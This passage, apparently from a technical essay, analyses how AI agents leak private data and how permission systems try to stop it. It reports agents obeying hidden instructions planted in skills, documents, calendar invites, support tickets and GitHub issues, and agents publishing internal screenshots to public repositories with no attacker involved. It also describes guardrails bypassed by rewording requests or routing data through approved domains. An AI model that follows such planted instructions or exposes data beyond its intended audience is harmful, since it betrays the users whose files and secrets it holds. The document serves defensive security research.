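Slack AI and Copilot leaked data through answers to questions. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that works across a user's mail, files and chats, leaked it through a tool call that its permission system approved automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the agent sends messages to its own user without approval, and that users can't change this.

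The exception looks reasonable, because the agent works with the user's own permissions and can't read anything the user can't. In terms of the allow-sets described earlier, *R* contains only the user, who is in *A(f)* for every fact the agent could include, so a check on the apparent recipient would never flag the message.

But Teams and Outlook load outside images when the user opens one of these messages. In PromptArmor's test, the hidden instructions were in a skill, a file that teaches an agent how to do a task. The user had found the file online and uploaded it. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent the user a Teams message containing images. The address of each image contained a download link for one of the user's recent files.

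Anyone who has one of these download links can use it without logging in. The images transmitted only a short piece of text for each file, but the attacker could then download the whole file. Limiting how much data an address may carry would therefore give little protection if the agent can create such links.

All five trials succeeded, which is enough to show that the exception was unsafe. They don't give a success rate for attacks in general, because there were so few and they all used the same injected text. The attack also worked when the testers chose the more advanced model Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. Copilot Cowork's record of its actions showed the user that it had sent a Teams message, but not what the message contained. Users can also schedule such a review to run every week, in which case nobody is watching when the agent writes the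 message.

Willison (2026), who drew attention to the finding on 26 May, thinks preventing such leaks is still the biggest challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor attributes the leak to the system's design, since each part worked as Microsoft intended. The agent could message its user, Teams could display images, and the file service could create download links.

PromptArmor mainly advises reducing what users, and therefore their agents, can open. Administrators can also block downloads from particular sites or of files with a particular sensitivity label, which would stop the agent from getting the download links. But this greatly limits users, who can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't print them, sync them or open them in Word or Excel.

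### What the fixes leave open

Displaying a message leaks data only if the message contains an address with the data in it and some program fetches that address. Most published fixes prevent one of these two steps. They are usually made in the software that displays the message, which the agent's developer may not control.

*The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, recommends that apps use Slack's setting to turn off link previews. A reader can still click the link. The setting also covers only one message, so if a colleague copies the link into another channel, Slack will preview it there by default.

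Restricting where a page can load images from is a remedy that predates all the incidents above. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blog's author reported image leaks to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft added a content security policy to Bing Chat that May. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show how attackers can get around such a policy through an approved domain. The policy also protects only the page that carries it, so one on Copilot's own page has no effect on Copilot Cowork's messages, which opened in Teams and Outlook.

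Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini recognises the addresses of external images and doesn't display the images, so EchoLeak's method would not work there. This approach avoids the risk of mistakes in a list of approved domains, but users lose any useful images from the web.

Gemini still shows ordinary links, except those that a system based on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, flags as suspicious. This check works better against phishing than against leaks, because a reputable site can still receive data it shouldn't have. The price-comparison site in the contract example would probably pass, since the harm came from the supplier's name and price that the agent had added to the address. OpenAI has since published checks on the address itself.

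A filter that removes links from an agent's output has to recognise every way of writing a link and act before the browser loads it. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's filter failed to recognise some links, and in SearchLeak, its markup safeguard acted too late. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed instead of afterwards. Filters can also block legitimate links, because people often ask agents for links and ordinary addresses contain many parameters that look like hidden data.

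Microsoft classes the blocking of images and untrusted links as a deterministic defence, meaning that it guarantees a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. Probabilistic defences, such as a classifier that catches most injections but not all, offer no such guarantee. A deterministic block is the better choice where one is available, but its guarantee covers only the attack its designers anticipated. In both Copilot incidents, data got out even though a rule blocked images from unapproved domains as intended.

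Companies also disagree about whether some of these leaks need fixing. Checkmarx, another security company, reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a leak in Copilot Chat that needed no click, because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability. Anyone who builds a permission system that assumes the chat program is safe has to check that its maker also treats such leaks as vulnerabilities, and check again when the program changes.

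These fixes don't apply when the agent fetches an address itself. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack, since fixed, in which Gemini's browsing tool sent a user's saved information and location to an outside server. Gemini's protections against leaks through images did not cover the tool. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a similar leak through the web-fetching feature of the personal version of Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in August 2026. In both cases the agent sent its request directly to the outside server, so a check on the destination could at least have detected it.

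## When an approved service or store passes data on

In the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot, an approved service contacted an outside server by fetching an attacker's address. An approved service can also expose data without contacting an outside server, by storing the data where the wrong person can open it. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which is separate from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

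### The right domain and the wrong account

Claude Cowork works on files in a folder that the user selects. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. A proxy stops that code from reaching any domain outside an allowlist. The list has to include Anthropic's API domain, api.anthropic.com, because the product can't work without it.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could get a user's data through Anthropic's own file storage. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property files and adds a document from the internet. The document contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asks for an analysis of the files, the agent follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate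 to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key, without having to ask the user for approval. The attacker can then open the file, which includes partial Social Security numbers, and ask Claude about it.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, the proxy let the request through, as its rules required, because the destination was api.anthropic.com. That domain showed only that Anthropic's computers would receive the request. The proxy did not check the key, which determines which customer's account the file ends up in. Anthropic was entitled to receive the user's files, since Claude has to read them to do its work, but the owner of the other account was not.

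Hardy's capabilities would not have prevented this. They stop a program from using its own authority on a target that a stranger has only named. Here the stranger also supplied the authority, because an API key both identifies an account and lets anyone who holds it add files there. An attacker who wants to receive data has good reason to share such a key.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain approves everything a program can do through it. In this case, allowing the agent to reach the model also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account. A company with a dozen approved domains may have approved hundreds of functions, most of which nobody considered when adding the domains.

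Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine, which reads requests to the company's API and passes only those that carry the session's own token. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address, because an indirect fetch of this kind got past Copilot's list of approved domains. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. Both requests carry valid keys, and the session's key can be identified only on the user's side.

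This was easier for Anthropic than it would be for most companies, because Anthropic issues the tokens and runs the service that accepts them. To do the same for another company's file-sharing site, the proxy would need to know which account is the user's and how the site identifies accounts. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) warns that many consumer services have the same weakness, because hidden instructions can include a key or login cookie for the attacker's account.

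The guide also criticises the preset "common dependencies" allowlist in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The list includes azure.com, the domain of Microsoft's cloud service, where customers can run their own servers. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated a leak through azure.com, and PromptArmor reported in May 2026 that the method still worked. Because the list is published, attackers also know that many users will have it.

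Rehberger had also found the Cowork flaw in Claude's chat product and reported it before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Cowork then had the same flaw because it used the same code environment, and it also had access to folders on people's computers.

The evidence doesn't fully support Anthropic's argument that defences in the model could not have helped because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. The key came from a downloaded document, not the user's settings, and a model judge with access to the session's history might have noticed that. In PromptArmor's tests, Claude Haiku followed the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in a different scenario, but these results don't show that every model would miss them. Checking the token is still the better defence because it works whether or not a model notices anything.

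### Stores that outsiders can read

An agent can also expose data by writing it somewhere that looks internal but that someone else can read. Security researchers have shown this with a calendar, a customer-support database and GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public or private repositories.

| Store | Apparent recipient | Eventual audience | Event that joined them |
|---|---|---|---|
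| Google Calendar | The user's own calendar | Everyone who could see event details there, including the attacker | The attacker viewed the new event |
| Supabase database | A ticket in the company's support system | The customer who had written the ticket | The customer reopened the ticket |
| GitHub | The user's own repository | Anyone on the internet | The agent published a proposed change in a public repository |

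The calendar case comes from *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, published by the security company Miggo in January 2026. Google's assistant Gemini reads a user's calendar to answer questions about it. An attacker sends the user an invitation with instructions in the description, and nothing happens until the user asks Gemini whether they are free on some day. Gemini then reads the invitation along with the other events. It creates a new event, writes a summary of that day's meetings in its description, and tells the user only that the time is free.

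The summary included private meetings. Google Calendar's privacy controls hid the original events from other people, but the controls applied to each event separately, so they did not protect the information copied into the new event. Under Denning's flow rule, a summary of private events would have been private too.

Miggo found that the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations. The same tool call could therefore expose a day's meetings at one company and nothing at another. Google confirmed the problem and mitigated it. Google already had a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but the instructions got past it because they read like something a user might ask for.

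Supabase provides databases to software developers and publishes a connector that lets agents query them. The connector is an MCP server, a program that links models to an outside service through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In 2025 a team at General Analysis showed how the connector could leak data. Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* retells the case in detail.

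A support site's database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each person may see. Customers can read their own tickets, and support staff can read the tickets assigned to them. The developers' AI assistant connects with a more powerful credential that the rules don't restrict. A customer writes a ticket that includes instructions for an AI system. When a developer asks the assistant to go through recent tickets, it follows the instructions, reads a table of secret access tokens and posts them in the ticket's thread, where the customer finds them.

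Row-level security was working correctly when the customer read them, because the rules allow customers to read their own tickets. Such rules control access to rows, regardless of where their text came from. The assistant could read a row that was closed to the customer and write to one that was open, so it could copy data from the first to the second, much as Charlie did with the mailbox in Bishop and Snyder's example.

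Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model to ignore any commands in the results, and had experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without removing it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. The advice is sound but hard for the people most at risk to follow, because, as Supabase notes, many who build software with AI have no separate test database and develop on the live one.

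In its current instructions, Supabase recommends limiting the connector to one project and to read-only queries. A read-only connector couldn't have written the tokens into the ticket. It could still have read them, and an agent that also had an email tool could have sent them elsewhere. Supabase therefore considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

The company explains the danger with Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support assistant wrote only to the company's own database, but the customer could read what it wrote there, so the database write was external communication. Someone who checks an agent for the trifecta by reading its list of tools could miss this.

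### Private code in public places

The oldest of the three cases involves GitHub. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a user with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. When the user asks an agent to look at the open issues, it reads one that contains an attacker's instructions. Following them, the agent collects information from the private repositories and publishes it in the public one through a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. In the demonstration, Claude 4 Opus revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

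The user had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so each tool call was within the user's rights. Invariant Labs concluded that the connector's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks the user to confirm each call by default, but many users choose to always allow calls.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this leak, because whether it allows a call depends on the earlier calls. It would also stop legitimate work that involves two repositories, such as updating a shared library and then the program that uses it. And it covers only repositories, so an agent could still read a private email and quote it in a public issue.

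That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the connector's tool calls in public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys, and blocking those that contain any. It acknowledged that the scan won't stop leaks of other data, so a salary or a relocation plan would still get through. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced an optional lockdown mode, which hides public-repository content written by people without permission to change the code. This makes an attack less likely but doesn't restrict where private data can go. It also hides bug reports from the public, so an agent can't sort them while the mode is on.

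A similar leak appeared in July 2026, this time from an agent running without a user present. Levi's *GitLost* describes research at the security company Noma on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. In the workflow Noma tested, the agent read issues, replied in comments, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Someone with no account in the organisation opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent replied with a public comment containing the contents of a file from a private repository.

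GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. The apparent recipient was whoever had opened the issue, and replying to that person was the agent's job. A permission system that blocked all comments would have made the workflow useless. The reply was harmful because it drew on a private repository, and the comment tool's arguments did not show that source. If the agent had been restricted to the repository where the issue appeared, it would have had no private data to reveal.

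### Screenshots for the reviewers

The largest known case involved no attacker. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reported on 30 September that coding agents had published images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. The security company Glow had found the images.

Heaton (2026) explains the cause in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Developers often ask an agent to change a program and show how it looked before and after. GitHub's command-line tool could add text to a pull request but could not attach a picture. People got around this by dragging the image into a browser, which an agent working in a terminal can't do. The agents instead uploaded the images to public repositories they had created for the purpose and linked to them from the private pull request. When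 Glow repeated the task in a laboratory, an agent did the same and explained that reviewers could not otherwise have seen the images.

The agent had stored the images in a public repository, where people other than the intended colleagues could see them. Everything looked right to the developer because the pull request was private and the images appeared where they should. The agent had asked for a public repository in its tool call, so a check on the repository's visibility could have caught the problem before the agent uploaded anything.

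Checks elsewhere were unlikely to find the leak. According to Heaton, 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, so a company that searched only its own GitHub organisation would have missed them. Tools that look for leaked passwords don't examine pictures. Lockdown mode would not have helped either, because no outsider had written anything for the agent to read.

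The 13,000 images are those Glow could find, whether or not outsiders opened them. Nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled safely in the same months, so the figure can't be turned into a rate. It still shows that agents in ordinary use have exposed data on a large scale, which the staged attacks on calendars and tickets could not show.

### An audience that changes later

The outsiders in the calendar, ticket and GitHub cases already had access when the agent wrote the data, so a thorough lookup at that moment could have found them. Often, though, outsiders gain access later, because a store keeps data for months or years while people join channels, share folders and connect new software. For a stored fact *f*, the condition *E* ⊆ *A(f)* therefore has to hold for as long as the store keeps it, which a single check at the time of writing can't ensure.

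Suppose an agent saves a customer list as test data in a private repository in March, and everyone with access to the repository is allowed to see the list. In June a developer deletes it. In July the team decides to release the code, and someone asks an agent to make the repository public. GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, so publishing the repository also publishes the deleted list.

The permission system correctly allowed the March call. The July call contains only a repository name and a new setting, so a scan would find no customer data in it. To judge that call, the permission system would need a record of what the repository holds and has held before. Changing who can read a store looks like an administrative detail in the tool call, but in effect it sends the store's entire contents to the new readers. The change is also easy to miss if a person makes it on a settings page,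 because the permission system then receives no tool call.

Connected services can change in a similar way. Anthropic notes that a company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and keep the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time after the company approves it. For example, an integration that only counted messages when it was approved may later start copying them elsewhere.

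Repeating the lookup before each write would help with later writes but not with data already in the store. It also depends on accurate records. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in the lockdown mode of GitHub's connector when several people share one server. The server used the first user's credentials to check whether each repository was private and who could change it, then cached the result and reused it for everyone else. If the first user couldn't see a repository and the next one could, the server made wrong decisions for the second, even if the repository's settings hadn't changed.

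### When the next reader is an agent

Other agents may also read what is in a store. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

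Staff then shared the working prompt in the company's Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might take the text as instructions. The team added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether an agent had picked up the prompt. A canary only allows detection after the fact and does not stop an agent from acting.

Everyone in that thread was allowed to read the prompt, and it contained no secret, so the post was harmless under the definition used for exposure. But the post could cause another agent that read it to leak its own data. A permission system that checks only whether confidential data reaches the wrong people would not flag such a post.

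Agents also enlarge the audience for ordinary data. If an agent reads a team channel and answers customers' questions, anything in the channel may reach a customer, so listing only the channel's members would make *E* too small. Lampson's transitivity rule applies to that agent as it does to any other program that receives the data.

In the attacks through the calendar, the support tickets and the GitHub issues, an outsider wrote instructions where an agent would read them, and the agent wrote private data back where the outsider could see it. Any store that both outsiders and a well-connected agent can use therefore carries a risk in each direction. Protecting one direction may be enough to stop an attack, either by limiting what comes in, as lockdown mode does, or by limiting what goes back, as read-only access does.

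Agents that delegate work to each other raise a related problem. Anthropic points out that a helper agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted pages and returning only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts those facts more because they came from the helper, an attacker who deceives the helper benefits from that extra trust.

### Memory

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. As Anthropic defines them, these include the product's built-in memory, files of standing instructions, the user's working folder and the saved state of scheduled agents. A note seems safe because its apparent recipient is the agent itself, but its eventual audience is everyone the agent deals with later.

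In the contract example, the purchasing agent might save a note of the price the firm now pays for steel, so that it can check future invoices. The permission system allows the note because nobody else can read it. Three weeks later, the manager asks the agent to get a quote from a competing supplier. The agent reads its notes and drafts an email that mentions the price to beat. When the email comes up for approval, the contract is no longer in the session, and nothing marks the price as confidential unless the memory stored that label with it.

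Memory can also preserve an attack. If an agent saves hidden instructions from a web page in its notes, it reloads them every time it starts, even if the original page has been deleted. The harmful tool call may then come in a session that contains no outside content. Anthropic expects that more agents will need classifiers that inspect their context at the start of a session. These classifiers might recognise a planted instruction but miss a steel price, because it looks like any other useful note.

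Codex has a setting that turns memories off when outside content is present, and PromptArmor lists it among its recommended options. The setting separates memory from the web pages and documents most likely to contain an attack. But an agent that mostly reads mail and websites could rarely use its memory with the setting on. The setting also wouldn't have kept the steel price out of the notes if the software treated the firm's own contract as internal.

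## Fixed rules on tools, commands and destinations

The Codex memory setting is a fixed rule because its result doesn't depend on what the note contains. Permission systems for coding agents usually apply such rules first, so that most tool calls don't need review by a model or a person.

### Lists of tools and commands

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool call passes through up to three tiers, and the first two use rules. Tier 1 combines the user's own rules with a built-in allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text. Tier 2 lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. A model judges only the calls that these two tiers haven't already allowed.

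Users of Claude Code can write rules that allow a tool call, deny it or make the program ask first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A more specific rule gets no priority. If a company denies every command that starts with "aws", the name of Amazon's cloud tool, an allow rule for the harmless command that lists stored files has no effect. This is inflexible, but it means nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding an allow rule.

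Rules for shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs, compare text. Claude Code splits up chained commands, so permission for one doesn't extend to the others. But different text can run the same program. A rule that denies "git push", which uploads code, doesn't match if an option comes between the two words. A rule about downloads from GitHub doesn't match if an option comes before the address, or if a short link redirects there. Such gaps cause needless prompts in allow rules and raise the miss rate in deny rules. Anthropic warns users not to treat a deny rule as a security boundary around a program.

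### Limits on folders and the network

A sandbox restricts what a program can do while it runs, however the command was written. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the one in Codex, which the operating system enforces. By default, commands can write only in the current workspace and can't use the network, and the agent has to ask before exceeding these limits. A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including the one for Codex's configuration. Claude Code's optional sandbox protects similar files, and Anthropic explains that a command able to edit them could give itself more permissions.

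Users who turn on network access in Codex can route it through a proxy with a list of domains. The list starts empty, so commands can't reach any outside site until someone adds an allowed domain. A deny entry always overrides an allow entry.

OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration its own staff use. The configuration automatically allows Microsoft's login site and every subdomain of openai.com, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Command rules let the agent look at pull requests and inspect servers without asking. Administrators set some of these limits so that employees can't override them. The company logs approvals and blocked connections.

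Web searches in this configuration must use OpenAI's stored copies of pages. According to the documentation, this reduces exposure to hostile live content. It also prevents one kind of leak, because a site's operator receives no request when the agent reads a stored copy.

### The case for rules

Unlike systems that rely on a model, a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent defences, tested five model-based systems on identical input more than once. Each repeated between 91% and 98% of its decisions.

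Rules also take little compute to apply. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and only the other 720 required a call to a reviewer model. An administrator can also read the rules before any agent runs and work out which calls will pass.

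Hidden instructions may change what the agent proposes, but they have no effect on a fixed rule such as a list of domains. Trębacz and colleagues found in testing that attackers could mislead their reviewer model into approving commands, and they don't expect such reviewers to offer firm guarantees. In their view, using a model means giving up determinism for expressivity, the ability to handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for.

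These are good reasons to trust that software will apply a rule as written, but they don't show that the rule permits the right things.

### When the name doesn't determine the effect

Like an approved domain, an approved tool can do more than its name suggests. On Windows, for example, opening a file at a network address can send the user's login credentials to the computer at that address. Anthropic therefore makes Claude Code ask before such reads in most modes, even when the user has allowed the whole reading tool. Anthropic makes a similar exception for commands that change folder and then run git, because git can execute programs stored in the new folder. These fixes are sensible, but someone had to discover each effect before writing the exception.

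Tier 2 relies on people being able to review and undo edits, which protects well against destruction but only weakly against exposure. Suppose the project folder contains a company's website and a server publishes every saved change. If the agent writes the price of steel into a draft page, the public can read it before anyone reviews the edit.

Domain rules are broader still. OpenAI's entry for its own subdomains has the same weakness that was behind the Claude Cowork incident, because a hostname doesn't identify an account. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leave. Docker, whose agent sandboxes also filter by domain, gives the same warning and adds that allowing such a domain also allows access to whatever its users have put there. Neither company's filter inspects traffic content by default, so both treat an upload to a private repository the same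 as one to a public repository.

Rules can also combine to permit more than the user intended. In Claude Code, a rule that lets the agent fetch pages from a named domain also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of allowed domains. A user who only meant to let the agent read a site has therefore also let sandboxed programs send data to it. A rule that allows a command also approves a second attempt outside the sandbox if the first fails inside it. A rule written to avoid prompts can then remove the stronger protection of the sandbox.

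### How broadly people write rules

Many users write rules that allow almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as "python" followed by anything. An interpreter runs any program it receives, including one the agent has just written, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as full access.

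The announcement doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to users who wrote a rule, the two groups together are about 24% of active users, so even on this lower reading, the rules of roughly one active user in four barely restricted the agent's commands.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", but give no figure. One user's configuration always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

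People at an AI company presumably know what an interpreter can do, so ignorance probably isn't the whole explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with frequent prompts. A strict default has a high false-block rate, and the user's quickest remedy is a rule that raises the miss rate far more than necessary. OpenAI advises naming a precise command in the rule, such as the one that runs a project's tests. This works for repeated tasks but helps less with the small one-off scripts that agents often write.

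Anthropic suspends the broad rules while auto mode is on, so that the commands they cover go to the model judge, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. It identifies these rules using a list of known interpreters and similar programs, and admits that the list is bound to be incomplete.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI's rule for whether ChatGPT loads a web address automatically comes closer to testing the effect of an action. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company rejected a list of well-known sites as insufficient. Many reputable sites redirect visitors, so a link can begin at an approved domain and end at an attacker's server. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

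The rule instead asks whether the exact address was already public, independently of the user's conversation. To find out, OpenAI uses a crawler, a program that explores public web pages and records their addresses as a search engine does. The check has three steps:

1. The agent proposes to load an address, for example to open an article or display an image.
2. The software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's index.
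3. If the address is there, it loads automatically. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

The crawler has no access to conversations or accounts. This is essential because an index built partly from users' chats might already contain a web address with someone's secret in it.

In the contract example, the exact-address check would almost certainly have stopped the price-comparison link from loading automatically, because nobody had published a web address combining that supplier and price. The address of the site's home page, which contains nothing about the contract, would have passed.

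The check doesn't stop the leak entirely, because the choice of public address can itself convey information. If an observer can see requests to *N* indexed addresses, a single request can convey at most log₂ *N* bits. For 1,000 addresses that is about 10 bits, whereas a newly composed address can hold whole sentences. Repeated requests can reveal more. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this remaining leak, and suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

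An address that reveals nothing can still fail the check, because the index may not include a page published this morning or a private document. The user then has to judge the warning, or the agent has to find another source. OpenAI says its confirmation requests show the user the information that would be sent, which is more useful than asking whether to trust the site.

The guarantee covers only data in the address. OpenAI says a page that passes the check may still contain false information or harmful instructions. The check also does not control what another company's software loads, such as Slack's link previews, and it protects only the products that use it. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but the macOS and iOS apps lacked it at first, and researchers found ways around it before OpenAI strengthened it in about August 2025.

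Anthropic has a similar rule for the Claude chat product. According to Willison (2026), the fetching tool may open only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Previously, the tool could also follow links inside pages it had already fetched, which let whoever wrote a page supply more addresses. In July 2026 a researcher used this exception to extract a user's name, city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since removed the exception.

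### Policies written for one task

A permanent allowlist has to cover everything a user might ask for, so it permits many actions that the current task doesn't need. Two projects from 2025 have a model write a narrower policy for each task, which ordinary software then enforces. Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed one of them, Conseca, in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), which argues that an action such as deleting an email can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Conseca gives reasons for each policy that a person can check. Because it uses only the user's request and other trusted information, hidden instructions in an email can't influence the policy.

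Progent, by Shi and colleagues, writes an allowlist that covers tools and their arguments. It updates the list as results come in, for example by restricting a tool to the file the agent has just found. These updates use facts that nobody knew at the start, but they also allow outside material to affect the list.

One of the tasks in Sharma and colleagues' study shows why those facts matter. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change the payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has also inserted text in the notice, asking the agent to change a different payment so that the money goes to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or neither.

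The user's request doesn't include 1,200, so a policy written from the request alone can't specify it. Sharma and colleagues tested AC4A, which writes its policy this way, with four amounts, of which only 1,200 was correct. AC4A allowed all four with one model and refused all four with a smaller one. Progent allowed all four with either model, including an increase to 12,000.

### Permissions that no task needed

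Security tests for agents usually report how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. If an agent ignores an attacker's instructions, it never makes the harmful call, so a lax permission system looks as good as a strict one. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested each defence directly on possible calls, without running the agent.

They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. For each task they generated calls it needed and calls it didn't, such as reading the wrong file, paying the wrong account or using an irrelevant tool. They offered these at different points in the task, which produced 10,471 tests. Each unneeded call has a weight for the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read of the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score, which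 they call over-privilege leakage, is

total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all the unneeded calls.

If a task has three unneeded reads and one unneeded payment, allowing only the reads gives a score of 3/30, or 0.1, while allowing only the payment gives 27/30, or 0.9. The score measures permissions left open, whether or not any data escapes.

The table shows results for two reference allowlists and three of the five defences, all of which used the model Claude Sonnet 5. The last column shows the number of attacks in the benchmark for which the system would have allowed every call the attacker needed.

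| Permission system | Leakage score | Needed calls allowed | Attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of tool names | 0.355 | 100% | 99 of 609 |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.301 | Not scored | 74 of 581 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 72% | 46 of 609 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 34 of 609 |
| Allowlist of exact arguments | 0.002 | 91% | 1 of 609 |

The allowlist of tool names contained only the tools that each task required, so it was much narrower than a typical user's list. It still left more than a third of the weighted harm possible because it did not restrict accounts, files or recipients. Sharma and colleagues wrote the list of exact arguments from the benchmark's answer key, which no real system has. That list shows how much a system could gain by knowing the right arguments in advance.

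Updating the policy during a task improved Progent's score, where lower is better. When Sharma and colleagues froze its first policy, the score rose from 0.103 to 0.161, while the share of needed calls it allowed hardly changed. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the score was 0.131 with updates and 0.162 without. But the updates made Progent less consistent. In 16 cases with Sonnet 5, it allowed a legitimate call at one point and refused it at another, although the task could be done correctly in either order.

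A defence with a low score can still prevent agents from completing many ordinary tasks. The scores for AC4A and Progent differed by less than 0.009, but agents completed only 50.5% of ordinary tasks under AC4A, compared with 87.6% both under Progent and with no defence.

The ranking of the defences is less certain than the gap between them and the two reference lists. The confidence intervals for Progent and AC4A overlap almost entirely. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules for what a task needs. Auto mode scores clearly higher than the other defences, partly because its designers meant it to stop dangerous actions and not every unnecessary one. That can't be the only reason, because tripling the weight of the most harmful calls lowers its score only to 0.279.

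Ajar also judges a call by whether the task needs it, which doesn't account for where the data goes later. If a manager asks for a summary in her team's channel, the task needs that post. Even the list of exact arguments would allow the post, whether or not an integration copies the channel to a partner.

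## Tracking labels from source to destination

Even an exact list of permitted arguments doesn't specify who may read the data in them. Taint tracking adds this information as labels, which software checks before each tool call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (June 2026) argues that agents need such a deterministic check because models make mistakes, attackers can steer them, and people who have to approve many actions become less vigilant. A policy engine that checks only labels gives the same answer even when the model is mistaken or has been manipulated.

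Most designs use two labels. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. There are three steps:

1. **Label.** When a tool returns an email, software attaches the set of people who may read it, usually the sender and the recipients, and marks it as trusted or untrusted.
2. **Combine.** Text that the agent derives from several sources may go only to people who could read all of them. It is untrusted if any source is.
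3. **Check.** Before a tool call sends the text to a sink, the policy engine tests whether everyone who would receive it there is a permitted reader.

If the sources have reader sets *L₁* to *Lₙ*, text derived from them has the reader set *L* = *L₁* ∩ … ∩ *Lₙ*. This is Denning's flow rule, written with readers instead of tags. If *S* is the set of people who can read the sink, the check is *S* ⊆ *L*.

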